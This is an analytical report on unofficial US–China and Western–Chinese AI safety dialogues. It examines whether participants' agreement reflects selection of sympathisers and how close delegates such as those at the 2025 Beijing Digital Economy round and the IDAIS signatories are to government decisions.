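# Who takes part in unofficial AI safety dialogues, and how close they are to power

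## What unofficial AI dialogues are and what their agreement can show

Unofficial AI dialogues are meetings at which scientists, former officials and policy experts from rival countries discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. The most prominent bring Chinese participants together with Americans or Europeans, because the United States and China lead AI development. Universities and think tanks usually host them. Some meetings end in a joint statement, such as a list of things that no AI system should be able to do, but many publish nothing. Supporters read the statements as a sign that the two countries could agree on rules for advanced AI. Sceptics reply that the participants agreed with one another before they arrived, and that nobody in power listens to them.

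### The three tracks

Diplomats classify international talks by who attends, and Track I talks are official talks between governments. American and Chinese officials held a Track I meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to DefenseScoop (2024), it was the first result of an agreement that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in late 2023. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

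Track II dialogues are unofficial talks among people who hold no government post or do not speak for their government. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses an older definition in which the parties are "private citizens or groups of individuals". The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023, are Track II dialogues.

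Track 1.5 talks lie between the two. They are unofficial, but some serving officials attend in a personal capacity. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, for example, met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with AI on its agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), relaying the Chinese state broadcaster, lists representatives of government agencies, local authorities and think tanks on the Chinese side, and the Asia Society, a New York institution, among the American participants. People attending as individuals would not usually be called "representatives" of agencies, so the personal capacity may mean rather little in practice.

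The labels record participants' formal status, which is a poor guide to their influence. In November 2023, half a dozen very senior retired American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. None of the Americans held a post, so the meeting counts as Track II. But The Wire China (2024) reports that Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to sound out the Chinese side a week before Biden was due to meet Xi.

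### Why the talks multiplied, and how many there are

Contact between the US and China had declined by 2022. The Wire China traces the decline of unofficial talks to the Trump years and the pandemic, and Beijing suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Unofficial meetings could fill part of the gap. Sarah Beran, at the time the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR, in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), that her colleagues used Track II meetings to float ideas for restoring military communications and then negotiated over them in the formal channels.

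AI gave people a new reason to meet. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the spring of 2024, according to Guest and Williams, senior politicians and academics in both countries had warned of catastrophic risk from AI, as had heads of AI companies, mostly in the United States. Some advocates of AI safety then promoted dialogues as a remedy. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide for organisers whose stated goal is to make such events as effective as possible at reducing large-scale risks from AI. Meetings with that purpose will tend to attract people who share it.

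Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, keeps a database of the meetings. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, counted eight dialogues since 2022. In September 2026, Jay Kimmel gave Concordia's figure as 12 in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the number of dialogues may not have grown by half.

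The eight are Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues between China and Western countries that focus on AI. Concordia seems to count a series of meetings as one dialogue, since it describes IDAIS, which had met twice by then, as one. A broad dialogue with AI as one of several agenda items, like the one in Beijing in August 2026, would presumably not count. Only two of the eight focused on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities. Concordia compares the eight with more than 40 US–China dialogues on all subjects. This gives a sense of scale, but the eight can't be treated as a share of the 40 because the larger number leaves out Europe.

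Kimmel, a former US diplomat who did his research at the AI policy centre GovAI, describes the 12 dialogues he counted as "Track IIs" between China and the West. He gives no list and does not say whether he included Track 1.5 dialogues. He mentions the number while describing the two years after the governments' last AI talks, so it could cover only that period. If he counted all AI dialogues since 2022, the total rose from eight to 12. If he counted only those about AI safety, it rose from two to 12. The number has almost certainly gone up, but the two counts don't show by how much.

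According to Concordia, participants in 2024 were mainly foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Only a minority of the dialogues are therefore between computer scientists worried about AI, but that minority includes IDAIS, whose participants have warned of human extinction in joint declarations.

### Two separate charges

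The first criticism of the dialogues is that they mostly gather people who were already sympathetic, meaning that before they were invited they believed advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that rival countries should cooperate to prevent it. Their agreement would then be a selection effect, reflecting how organisers chose the group rather than what the wider population thinks. The second criticism is that participants lack access, the ability to present their views to the people who make a decision.

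Critics often combine these two complaints in the phrase "talking shop", but the first concerns what a joint statement is evidence of, and the second concerns what it can achieve. Neither complaint implies the other, since a person can fit both, only one, or neither.

| | Close to power | Far from power |
|---|---|---|
| Already sympathetic | A scientist who warns in public about losing control of AI and also briefs ministers; a safety-minded executive at a leading AI company | A professor who signs open letters but knows no officials; a researcher at a small AI safety charity |
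| Not already sympathetic | A retired general or former trade negotiator whom organisers invite for rank and contacts; a government adviser who sees AI chiefly as a race | An economist of digital trade who thinks talk of catastrophe overblown; a start-up engineer with no view on the matter |

A statement from people in the top left cell may reach a minister quickly while revealing almost nothing about how widely others share its concerns. One from people in the bottom right cell would be striking evidence of opinion but would probably have no effect. The most valuable signatures come from people in the bottom left cell, because their agreement is new information and they can take it to someone with influence.

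Some dialogues do recruit from the bottom row. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing among former officials, academics, think-tank experts and people from industry. They discussed the digital economy, including semiconductors, so participants did not have to fear an AI catastrophe to join, and they still produced a common text. But this was the eighth round of the series, and people who keep coming back to a US–China dialogue presumably think it is worth having. They may share the part of the sympathetic view that favors cooperation between rivals without sharing the fear of an AI catastrophe.

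The two properties are logically independent but may well go together in practice. A government that dislikes talk of AI catastrophe can stop consulting the scientists who engage in it, and an election can move someone from the left column to the right overnight. People also change their minds, which matters for the first charge. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that he had lately perceived a shift among his Chinese counterparts, who now regard AI as too important not to discuss, even from a position of weakness. If a dialogue persuades doubters, their agreement at the end is fairly strong evidence. Shanahan's remark is one participant's impression, and it concerns willingness to talk more than belief in catastrophe, but it is the right kind of evidence to look for. A list of signatories records only people's final positions,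 so it can't show whether the dialogue changed them.

### The inference in numbers

A small calculation shows how much the first charge matters. Suppose that either 30% or 60% of a country's AI experts share the concern about catastrophe, and that an observer wants to know which. Pick ten experts at random, and suppose that all ten turn out to share it. If the true figure is 60%, the chance of this is 0.6 multiplied by itself ten times, or about six in a thousand. If the true figure is 30%, the chance is about six in a million. The ratio between the two is

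(0.6 / 0.3)^10 = 2^10 = 1,024.

The panel's unanimous agreement is thus 1,024 times as likely if the higher figure is correct as if the lower one is. An observer who first thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 99.9% sure of the higher one.

Now suppose the organisers invite only people who already share the concern. All ten will agree whether the true figure is 60% or 30%. The ratio is 1, so the observer learns nothing about the country's experts from their agreement, however many people take part.

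Real organisers fall between these extremes. Suppose a sympathiser is *w* times as likely as anyone else to receive and accept an invitation. With the same two hypotheses and a large pool of experts, each agreeing participant multiplies the odds by (0.6*w* + 1.4) / (0.6*w* + 0.4). This gives the following results for a unanimous panel of ten.

| How much likelier a sympathiser is to attend | Odds in favour of 60% over 30% |
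|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1,024 to 1 |
| 3 times | about 42 to 1 |
| 10 times | about 4 to 1 |
| 100 times | about 1.2 to 1 |
| Only sympathisers attend | 1 to 1 |

Even a moderate tilt in who joins the panel removes most of the evidence. A tilt by a factor of ten can arise without any plot by the organisers, because scientists recommend colleagues they respect and sceptics decline to fly a long way to discuss a danger they do not believe in. The calculation is also valid only if the ten form their views separately. If they are co-authors who all follow one senior figure, their agreement counts as a single observation, and the ratio drops to 2.

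Unanimity should also raise suspicion because, even if 60% of experts shared the concern, a random panel of ten would all agree only about once in 165 tries. An observer who sees ten out of ten should first suspect that the panel was not random, or that the drafters softened the text until everyone could sign it. Published statements also come only from dialogues that set out to publish something, and outsiders cannot count the disagreements in the rest. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several Track II discussions of AI in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people there speak more candidly because they feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

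### What agreement among sympathisers still shows

Such a statement still shows that people on both sides have these concerns. That is a modest finding, but a few eminent, named signatories, however the organisers found them, are enough to refute claims that no serious Chinese scientist worries about losing control of AI, or that the worry is merely an American device for holding China back.

The statement also shows which specific proposals such people can accept together. The selection effect matters much less here, because two scientists who both fear a catastrophe may still disagree about what to do. Guest and Williams list questions that a Track II meeting could take up, including which risks need international handling at all, which "red lines" developers should not cross, and whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. When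 an American and a Chinese participant sign the same answer, they have found wording that at least one informed person in each country can defend at home.

Failure to agree would be stronger evidence than agreement. If people who already want cooperation cannot agree on, say, how to inspect data centres, negotiators who start out hostile are unlikely to manage it. A dialogue among sympathisers can therefore serve as a first test that is easy to run. Failure counts heavily against a proposal, while success mostly shows that it is worth testing with less sympathetic participants.

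### Three levels of agreement

Much of the misunderstanding about these dialogues comes from confusing agreement among the participants, agreement among a country's experts, and agreement between governments.

A signed statement shows, almost by definition, that the participants agree, though they may understand its wording differently. Concordia AI points out that the Chinese term for AI safety, *réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*, also covers AI security, the protection of AI systems from attack. An American who signs a call for more "AI safety" and a Chinese colleague who signs the translation may therefore have different programmes in mind.

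Signatures on a dialogue's statement show only that at least that many experts hold the view. Showing that a country's experts agree requires other evidence, such as a survey of people who weren't chosen for their opinions, or a statement that known doubters have also signed.

Governments reach an agreement when people with authority commit the state to it. China and the United States have made such commitments on AI, though in general terms. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and in March 2024 China was among the more than 120 countries that co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. Governments do not need expert consensus to reach such agreements. Kimmel notes that either government may want talks to look like a responsible power, or to pad out a summit document, while intending to do nothing. Expert consensus is also not enough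 to produce an agreement, because a government weighs matters that scientists can leave aside, such as export controls on chips or the fear that a safety deal is a covert way to contain a rival.

How often ideas from unofficial meetings become official policy is disputed. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, says that consensus statements from unofficial dialogues informed later official negotiations. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, written for potential funders of such meetings, says that public accounts of their value are "extremely fuzzy" about how building trust or finding common ground affects what states do. This criticism seems fair, since "informed" could mean that a negotiator rewrote a clause or only that an aide saw a press release. Determining which happened would require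 knowing which participant spoke to which official and what the government's position was beforehand.

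## How to judge how close a participant is to government decisions

Most joint statements end with a list of participants and their titles, which is often the only public evidence of whether any of them had access to a government. These titles can mislead. The published list for the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, identifies the leader of the American delegation, Dennis Blair, as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. Blair is also a retired admiral and, according to ChinaFile's *Dennis Blair*, a former Director of National Intelligence, the official who leads the American intelligence agencies.

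### How an idea gets from a dialogue into policy

An idea moves from an unofficial dialogue into official policy in several steps, a process called transfer. Participants first have to accept the idea and then recast it in terms their own government might consider. Someone then has to put it before an official who can act on it. Dalia Dassa Kaye, a political scientist, described a similar sequence in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), her study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, and stressed how easily hostile politics at home can stop it. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), discusses transfer together with the problem of evaluating dialogues. The two are linked because outsiders rarely see any of these steps happen.

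Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians over several decades, looked for participants who were politically influential but held no office. They could explore an idea without committing anyone to it, and leaders might still listen to them afterwards.

The Digital Economy dialogue reaches governments partly through documents. At the end of each round, the two delegations write a consensus agreement. The American organiser, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), and its Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, share it with agencies in both governments. The 2025 participants proposed that Track II talks on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, supply a "technical menu" for official negotiators, and that governments formally link such channels to Track I talks in 2026.

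When a government does what a dialogue recommended, that does not by itself show that the dialogue influenced the decision. The October 2024 agreement called on both governments to continue their official AI talks, and a year later the participants described official contact on digital issues as inadequate and inconsistent. The 2025 agreement called for bilateral talks on AI safety and security, and in 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi announced an official AI dialogue. However, plenty of other people had asked for the same talks, and nothing public connects the presidents' decision to the 2025 agreement.

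R. David Edelman, a former US official, made a more modest case for Track II in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast published on 1 July. Edelman has spent seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security run by Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. His host and fellow participant, Ryan Hass, had heard scepticism about Track II both inside government and since leaving it, and asked Edelman to reply. Edelman said that outsiders can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. Officials can then adopt an idea, take part of it or reject it. He added that officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies of every question, so they depend on outsiders for some of that work. He conceded that Track II can never claim more access than Track I, and can only hope to bring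 better ideas than governments would otherwise get.

Edelman is defending his own work, but the concession makes his defence more credible. It also changes what critics have to show, because a dialogue with modest contacts could still be worthwhile if its ideas were good. But officials still have to hear those ideas, and a retired admiral with a mediocre proposal may get a meeting when a graduate student with an excellent one would not. Deniability also makes influence hard to measure. A government that quietly adopts an idea has no reason to credit its source, so a lack of acknowledged successes is weak evidence of failure, and organisers' claims of success are equally hard to check. The formal links that the Digital Economy participants want would make it easier to see when ideas reach governments, but would also make it harder for governments to disown what the participants said.

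### What closeness costs

People close to a government have more to lose by speaking freely. If a serving official suggests a concession, the other side may take it as an offer, and the official's superiors may take it as disloyalty. An adviser who wants to stay on a committee has to consider how the ministry will react to a remark. People who have retired can speak more freely, though this is less true of Americans who hope to return to office under the next president.

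In Southeast Asia, research institutes with close government ties ran many of the unofficial dialogues. Those ties helped the institutes get a hearing from officials, but made it harder for them to criticise policy or propose something officials did not want. Herman Kraft called this the "autonomy dilemma" in a 2000 article. Kelman preferred influential people without office in order to get some access and some independence, but this doesn't remove the dilemma, because their influence usually depends on staying in favour.

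Sometimes the restriction is written down. The charter for the advisory committee on the digital economy at the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (2026) lets members cite their membership in personal public statements only if they make clear that they are not speaking for the committee or the government. This is a light restriction, since members can still say what they like as individuals.

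Off-the-record rules make candour easier by concealing who said what, but they leave outsiders with only the published text. Readers can check that text for admissions that are awkward for a delegation's own government. The 2024 agreement of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations includes an account of recent events, in which the Chinese side lists American restrictions on chips, data and investment, and the American side lists China's restrictions on foreign companies. Neither side criticises its own government in that account. The 2025 text goes a little further. The Americans recognised that China's controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, affect American industry, and the Chinese acknowledged that the controls could reduce China's market share. Both admissions concern economic effects, and neither delegation said that its government had been wrong. The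 private discussion may well have been franker.

### Six tests

A participant's current office is the easiest thing to establish, because delegation lists and agency websites usually give it. The 2024 delegation included You Jing, who directed the international exchange office of Beijing's municipal bureau of economy and information technology. If a municipal post counts as government office, You Jing's attendance made the meeting Track 1.5, although the organisers called it Track II. But a city office for international exchanges has no say over American chip exports or China's national policy on AI safety. Seniority is harder to judge when reports are vague. MLex gave no names or ranks for the agency representatives at the Track 1.5 meeting in August 2026, so they could have been anyone from note-takers to vice-ministers.

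People who hold no government office can also influence governments, so looking only for official titles would miss participants like Yancy Molnar. Molnar, who attended the Digital Economy dialogue in 2025, represents the insurer Chubb before the US administration and Congress, according to Drexel LeBow's *Yancy Molnar*. In an earlier job at Chrysler, he worked with both the administration and Congress to secure government loans for the carmaker during the financial crisis.

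Past government posts appear more often in biographies than on delegation lists, which tend to give only current posts. The time since a person left office matters because former colleagues also retire and a new administration may distrust people who served the old one. Even so, someone who left long ago may still be close to government. Stephen Orlins worked in the State Department's legal office from 1976 to 1979 (NCUSCR, 2021), so he had been out of government for 46 years when he went to Beijing. But he has been president of NCUSCR since 2005, and NCUSCR convenes the dialogue and passes its conclusions to officials.

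A standing advisory role gives someone regular contact with a ministry. These roles appear in official membership lists and biographies, but a member may leave one off a dialogue's participant list, particularly if citing it means adding a disclaimer. The title also doesn't show how often the committee meets or whether anyone takes its advice. Some scholars work with ministries without holding an advisory seat. Tu Xinquan, a trade specialist on the Chinese side in 2025, has received research grants from the ministries of commerce, education and finance, according to a University of Adelaide biography. A commissioned study might give him more contact with officials than a committee would, or officials might not read it.

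Briefings to officials come closer to showing that participants use their access. In October 2025 NCUSCR held a separate dialogue on strategic security in Guizhou, in south-west China. Afterwards the American participants went to Beijing and met Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, Lu Kang of the Communist Party's International Department and representatives of the army's Academy of Military Sciences, and then the American ambassador, David Perdue. This is unusually good evidence because NCUSCR named the officials, but it doesn't show what the participants told them, and senior officials receive foreign delegations partly as a courtesy. Most of the people they met were also Chinese officials, so the meetings show less about the Americans' access to their own government. The public learns about more delicate conversations, such as those between the Pentagon and the retired officers who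 went to Beijing in 2023, through journalists, if at all.

An official who listens to a participant may have no power over the issue. The 2025 agreement recommends looser controls on chips without national-security uses, a mutual promise not to launch cyberattacks on AI data centres, and a high-level dialogue on loss of control of AI. The US Commerce Department restricts exports to Chinese companies named on its Entity List, so a contact there would help with chips but be of little use on cyberattacks, which are a matter for the White House, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Laws and official announcements show who is formally responsible, but a president may overrule the department, and an aide with no formal authority may draft the decision.

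Access may also end when a government changes. American trade advisory committees work under four-year charters. The Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative establish each new term, according to the International Trade Administration, so even a standing seat can lapse. Power does not pass between parties in China, but contacts there can be lost faster. *Big Breaking News from China's Ministry of National Defense!* (Erickson, 2025) reported on 17 October 2025 that the ministry had announced the expulsion of nine top officers from the military and the party, including General He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The Digital Economy dialogue opened in Beijing 11 days later, and its participants asked both governments for contact points that would survive political and bureaucratic change.

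The best evidence of durable access is a record of officials consulting the same person under several administrations. Long attendance at dialogues is much weaker evidence, because someone who never had much access can keep attending after the government changes.

### The Beijing delegations of October 2025

The list published after the Beijing meeting has 24 participants, 16 of them Chinese and eight American. NCUSCR describes the dialogue's participants as evenly divided between the two countries, but this time the Chinese side was hosting and brought twice as many people. None of the titles on the list shows a current or former government post.

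Biographies change how close participants appear to be to government decisions. The coding below uses them for four of the Chinese participants and seven of the Americans, and treats the other 13 people as unknown. Only government and military posts count as past office, so Gong Ke's presidencies of Tianjin and Nankai universities do not. "None shown" means that the biography mentions no such role, though the person may still have held one.

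| Participant | Past office, and years since leaving it | Standing advisory role |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese delegation** | | |
| Xu Lin (leader) | Director general at the national planning agency; official work as late as 2017 | Possible: council of a regional development zone |
| Gong Ke | None shown | Chairs an education ministry committee |
| Hao Yeli | Major general in the army; more than 7 years | None shown |
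| Tu Xinquan | None shown | None shown, but ministries have funded research |
| Peng Lihui, Wang Junjie, Cai Yimao, Wang Chunhui, Xu Peixi, Li Wei, Qu Qiang, Zhang Weizhi, Xiao Qian, Liang Zheng, Wen Zhumu, Wang Hongmei | Unknown | Unknown |
| **American delegation** | | |
| Dennis Blair (leader) | Director of National Intelligence; 15 years | None shown |
| Clifford Chiu | None shown | Possible: unnamed government bodies |
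| Yancy Molnar | None shown | None shown |
| Stephen Orlins | State Department legal office; 46 years | None shown |
| Paul Triolo | Senior government posts; at least 6 years | None shown |
| Graham Webster | None shown | None shown |
| Naomi Wilson | Acting Asia-Pacific director at Homeland Security; about 10 years at most | None shown |
| Ryan Cunningham | Unknown | Unknown |

The totals for all six tests are as follows.

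| Test | Chinese (16) | American (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Present office | None listed | None listed |
| Past office | 2 yes, 2 none shown, 12 unknown | 4 yes, 3 none shown, 1 unknown |
| Standing advisory role | 1 yes, 1 possible, 2 none shown, 12 unknown | 1 possible, 6 none shown, 1 unknown |
| Briefed officials about this meeting | 16 unknown | 8 unknown |
| Reaches an office that decides the matter | 16 unknown | 8 unknown |
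| Access would survive a change of government | 16 unknown | 8 unknown |

At least six of the 24 are therefore former officials or officers. They are four of the seven Americans with biographies and two of the four Chinese with biographies, and these numbers are too small to show whether the Americans were better connected. If the biographies are complete, the true number is four or five of all eight Americans and between two and 14 of all 16 Chinese. The result for present office is fairly reliable, because the organisers openly printed You Jing's municipal post in 2024 and would probably have done the same again.

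Xu Lin may be the best connected of the 24. He led the drafting of China's 13th Five-Year Plan, took part in negotiating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and helped draft the report to the Communist Party's 2017 congress, according to Caixin. Blair held a higher office, but he left it in May 2010. Triolo spent more than 25 years in the US government and gave analytic support to the president, according to ChinaFile. Wilson's experience fits the dialogue's agenda most closely. She worked on agreements arising from Xi's 2015 state visit to the United States, according to New America's *Naomi Wilson*, and led cybersecurity cooperation with Asia.

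Several participants' closeness to government decisions is hard to judge. Caixin Global identifies Gong as chairman of an education ministry committee on postgraduate AI education, which has little to do with loss of control or chip exports. An older biography, the World Robot Conference's *Biography of Professor GONG Ke*, also lists him as a member of an industry ministry communications committee, which would be more relevant to the talks on mobile networks if he still belongs to it. He has no government post, but the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Tianjin city government founded his institute, according to CINGAI's *Profile*. Chiu, a private-equity adviser, sits on government and non-governmental bodies in the United States and Hong Kong, according to Vista Equity Partners' *Clifford Chiu*, which doesn't specify which government he advises or on what. Webster's biography, CISAC's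 *Graham Webster*, lists no government service. It records that he ran Yale Law School's Track II dialogues with China from 2012 to 2017, which shows long experience of unofficial talks but is little evidence of access to officials.

Lists from earlier rounds show that the American group has changed less than the Chinese one. Seven of the eight Americans had attended the previous round in Washington, compared with eight of the 16 Chinese. Five of the Americans and two of the Chinese had been at the first round in March 2019, whose list the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations also published. The American group therefore stayed largely the same from the first Trump administration through the Biden administration and into the start of Trump's second term. People who have met that often can probably speak more openly, but they bring fewer new contacts. Some of the Chinese participants'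 contacts may also overlap, since three of them hold positions at the China Electronics Chamber of Commerce and two at the same Tsinghua institute.

A delegation list can leave out much of a participant's career, including military service. In 2025 Hao Yeli was listed as a member of the electronics chamber's expert committee with a doctorate in management. But Hao used the title of retired major general in *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty*, and Schneier (2018), in *Article from a Former Chinese PLA General on Cyber Sovereignty*, identified Hao as chair of the Guanchao Cyber Forum, the dialogue's first Chinese partner. Similarly, Lyu Jinghua was listed in 2019 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Lyu was also a retired Chinese colonel who had worked at the army's Academy of Military Science until 2016, according to the Centre for Humanitarian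 Dialogue's *Jinghua Lyu*.

The delegation list omits other connections too. Xiao Qian, one of the 12 Chinese participants coded as unknown, has a second channel to American experts as Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The investment firm General Atlantic is not on the list, but NCUSCR features the Digital Economy dialogue on a web page for the firm. The list also cannot show who chose the participants, who spoke most during the four days, or whom the participants contacted after returning home.

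## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: who is invited and who signs

IDAIS publishes the names, and usually the job titles, of the people who sign its statements, so it is easier to check for a selection effect here than in most dialogues. It has held five meetings since October 2023 and issued a joint statement each time.

### Five meetings and what they asked for

Four scientists convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang used to be president of the Chinese search company Baidu. ITU dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023, about two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit. FAR.AI,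 a non-profit that does research on AI safety, organised the meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

The 19 signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to register powerful models and require independent audits, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (full text in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023).

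The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. Its 24 signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, proposed red lines for AI development. On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. This is the organisers' own account, and it does not name the officials.

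In September 2024 the series moved to Venice, where the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, was co-host and 31 people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The statement asks states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, developers to make a detailed case that a powerful model is safe before releasing it, and governments and philanthropists to fund independent research on how to check such claims. It says this funding should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development, but the version reproduced in Nathan Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* has a target of one third. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, so he may have been working from an earlier draft. If so, the signatories or the organisers later dropped the number, and even this group found some of its demands hard to agree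 on.

Thirty-two people signed the statement from the Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, were partners. The signatories asked governments to make developers test and monitor advanced models, called for red lines that an international body could verify, and urged research on systems that are safe by design. Participants again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The meeting ended a day before the World AI Conference, which Premier Li Qiang opened in the same city, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

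Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that all four founders signed again at the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the meeting. In the London statement, the signatories ask states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They recommend testing models before release, restricting access to the most dangerous ones and making it compulsory to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

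The non-profit Safe AI Forum has run the series since 2023, at first as a project inside FAR.AI. It takes no money from companies that develop AI, according to IDAIS. Good Ventures lists two grants to the Forum totalling $1,167,513, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists a further $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. This funding avoids a commercial conflict of interest, but a funder that aims to reduce AI risk has little reason to pay for a meeting of people who doubt that the risk exists.

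### What the signatories do for a living

The table sorts the signatories of the first four meetings by profession. Each person counts once per meeting.

| Meeting | Signatories | University or research institute | Company | Think tank or charity | Current or former official | Other or unstated | Based in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
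| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 17 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 17 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

The coding follows the titles printed on the lists. Anyone whose title shows past or present public office counts as an official, and everyone else is classified by the first job listed. The later lists give no job for four people. Fu Ying and Dan Baer count as officials because Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and Baer is a former American ambassador. The other two are in the "unstated" column.

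Some of the researchers work for bodies close to a state. Leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed at the first three meetings, and Guest and colleagues describe the academy as a quasi-government organisation with central and municipal funding. Two Shanghai signatories work at a research academy under China's industry ministry, and Kwok-Yan Lam runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute from a university. Moving all these people into the officials column would raise its figures to three, five, eight and four. There is also some error in the other direction, as Ed Felten signed at Ditchley Park as a Princeton professor but had been deputy chief technology officer of the United States.

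The totals are also slightly uncertain. IDAIS's signatory profiles list 20, 25 and 33 names for the first three meetings, because they add an organiser to the first two and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song to the third.

Researchers account for 64 of the 106 signatures, though several of them study law or public policy rather than computing. Few people from companies signed, and nearly all who did are Chinese. The only signatory employed by a Western frontier developer was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai.

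The 106 signatures come from 58 people. Six of them signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. People who organise the series or work for its organisers account for 13 of the signatures, including five of the 31 in Venice. The number of signatures is a better measure of support without these 13, though there is nothing improper about organisers and their staff signing.

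### How many were worried before they came

A signatory's earlier opinions are harder to code than a job. The next table treats prior concern about catastrophe as established if the person

- had signed a previous IDAIS statement,
- had convened the series or helped to organise it,
- had a printed title at a body devoted to AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) or to extreme risks from AI, or
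- was already famous for warning about the danger.

Convening a meeting counts as evidence of concern about AI risk. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) gives the purpose of the first meeting as preventing worst-case outcomes up to and including human extinction, and a sceptic would be unlikely to convene a meeting for that purpose. Only two people qualify solely because their concern was already well known: Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book on existential risk. All uncertain cases go into the last column, which indicates missing evidence rather than scepticism.

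| Meeting | Had signed an earlier IDAIS statement | New, prior concern established | New, not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | – | 8 | 11 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Venice, 2024 | 16 | 3 | 12 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 21 | 2 | 9 |

At least eight of the 19 signatories at Ditchley Park had therefore shown concern beforehand, as had at least 23 of the 32 in Shanghai. These counts leave out signatures on other public statements. Including those would add people such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Dawn Song, who both signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023.

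Most of the increase comes from returning signatories. Anyone who signed in Beijing had publicly voiced concern before the Venice meeting, but may have become convinced in Beijing. If each of the 58 people is counted only at their first signature, prior concern is established for 16 and unknown for 42. Some of the 42 may have arrived as doubters, but the organisers do not mention anyone changing their mind, which they would have good reason to publicise. Some newcomers had reasons to resist. Zhang Peng, who heads the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed in Beijing, though red lines could restrict what their companies build.

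The lists also leave out people who attended but did not sign. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent participants in Shanghai, but he is not listed as a signatory, even though his laboratory was a partner in the event. He may have disagreed with the text, found signing awkward because of his position, or left early.

### The 2023 guide and how selection arises

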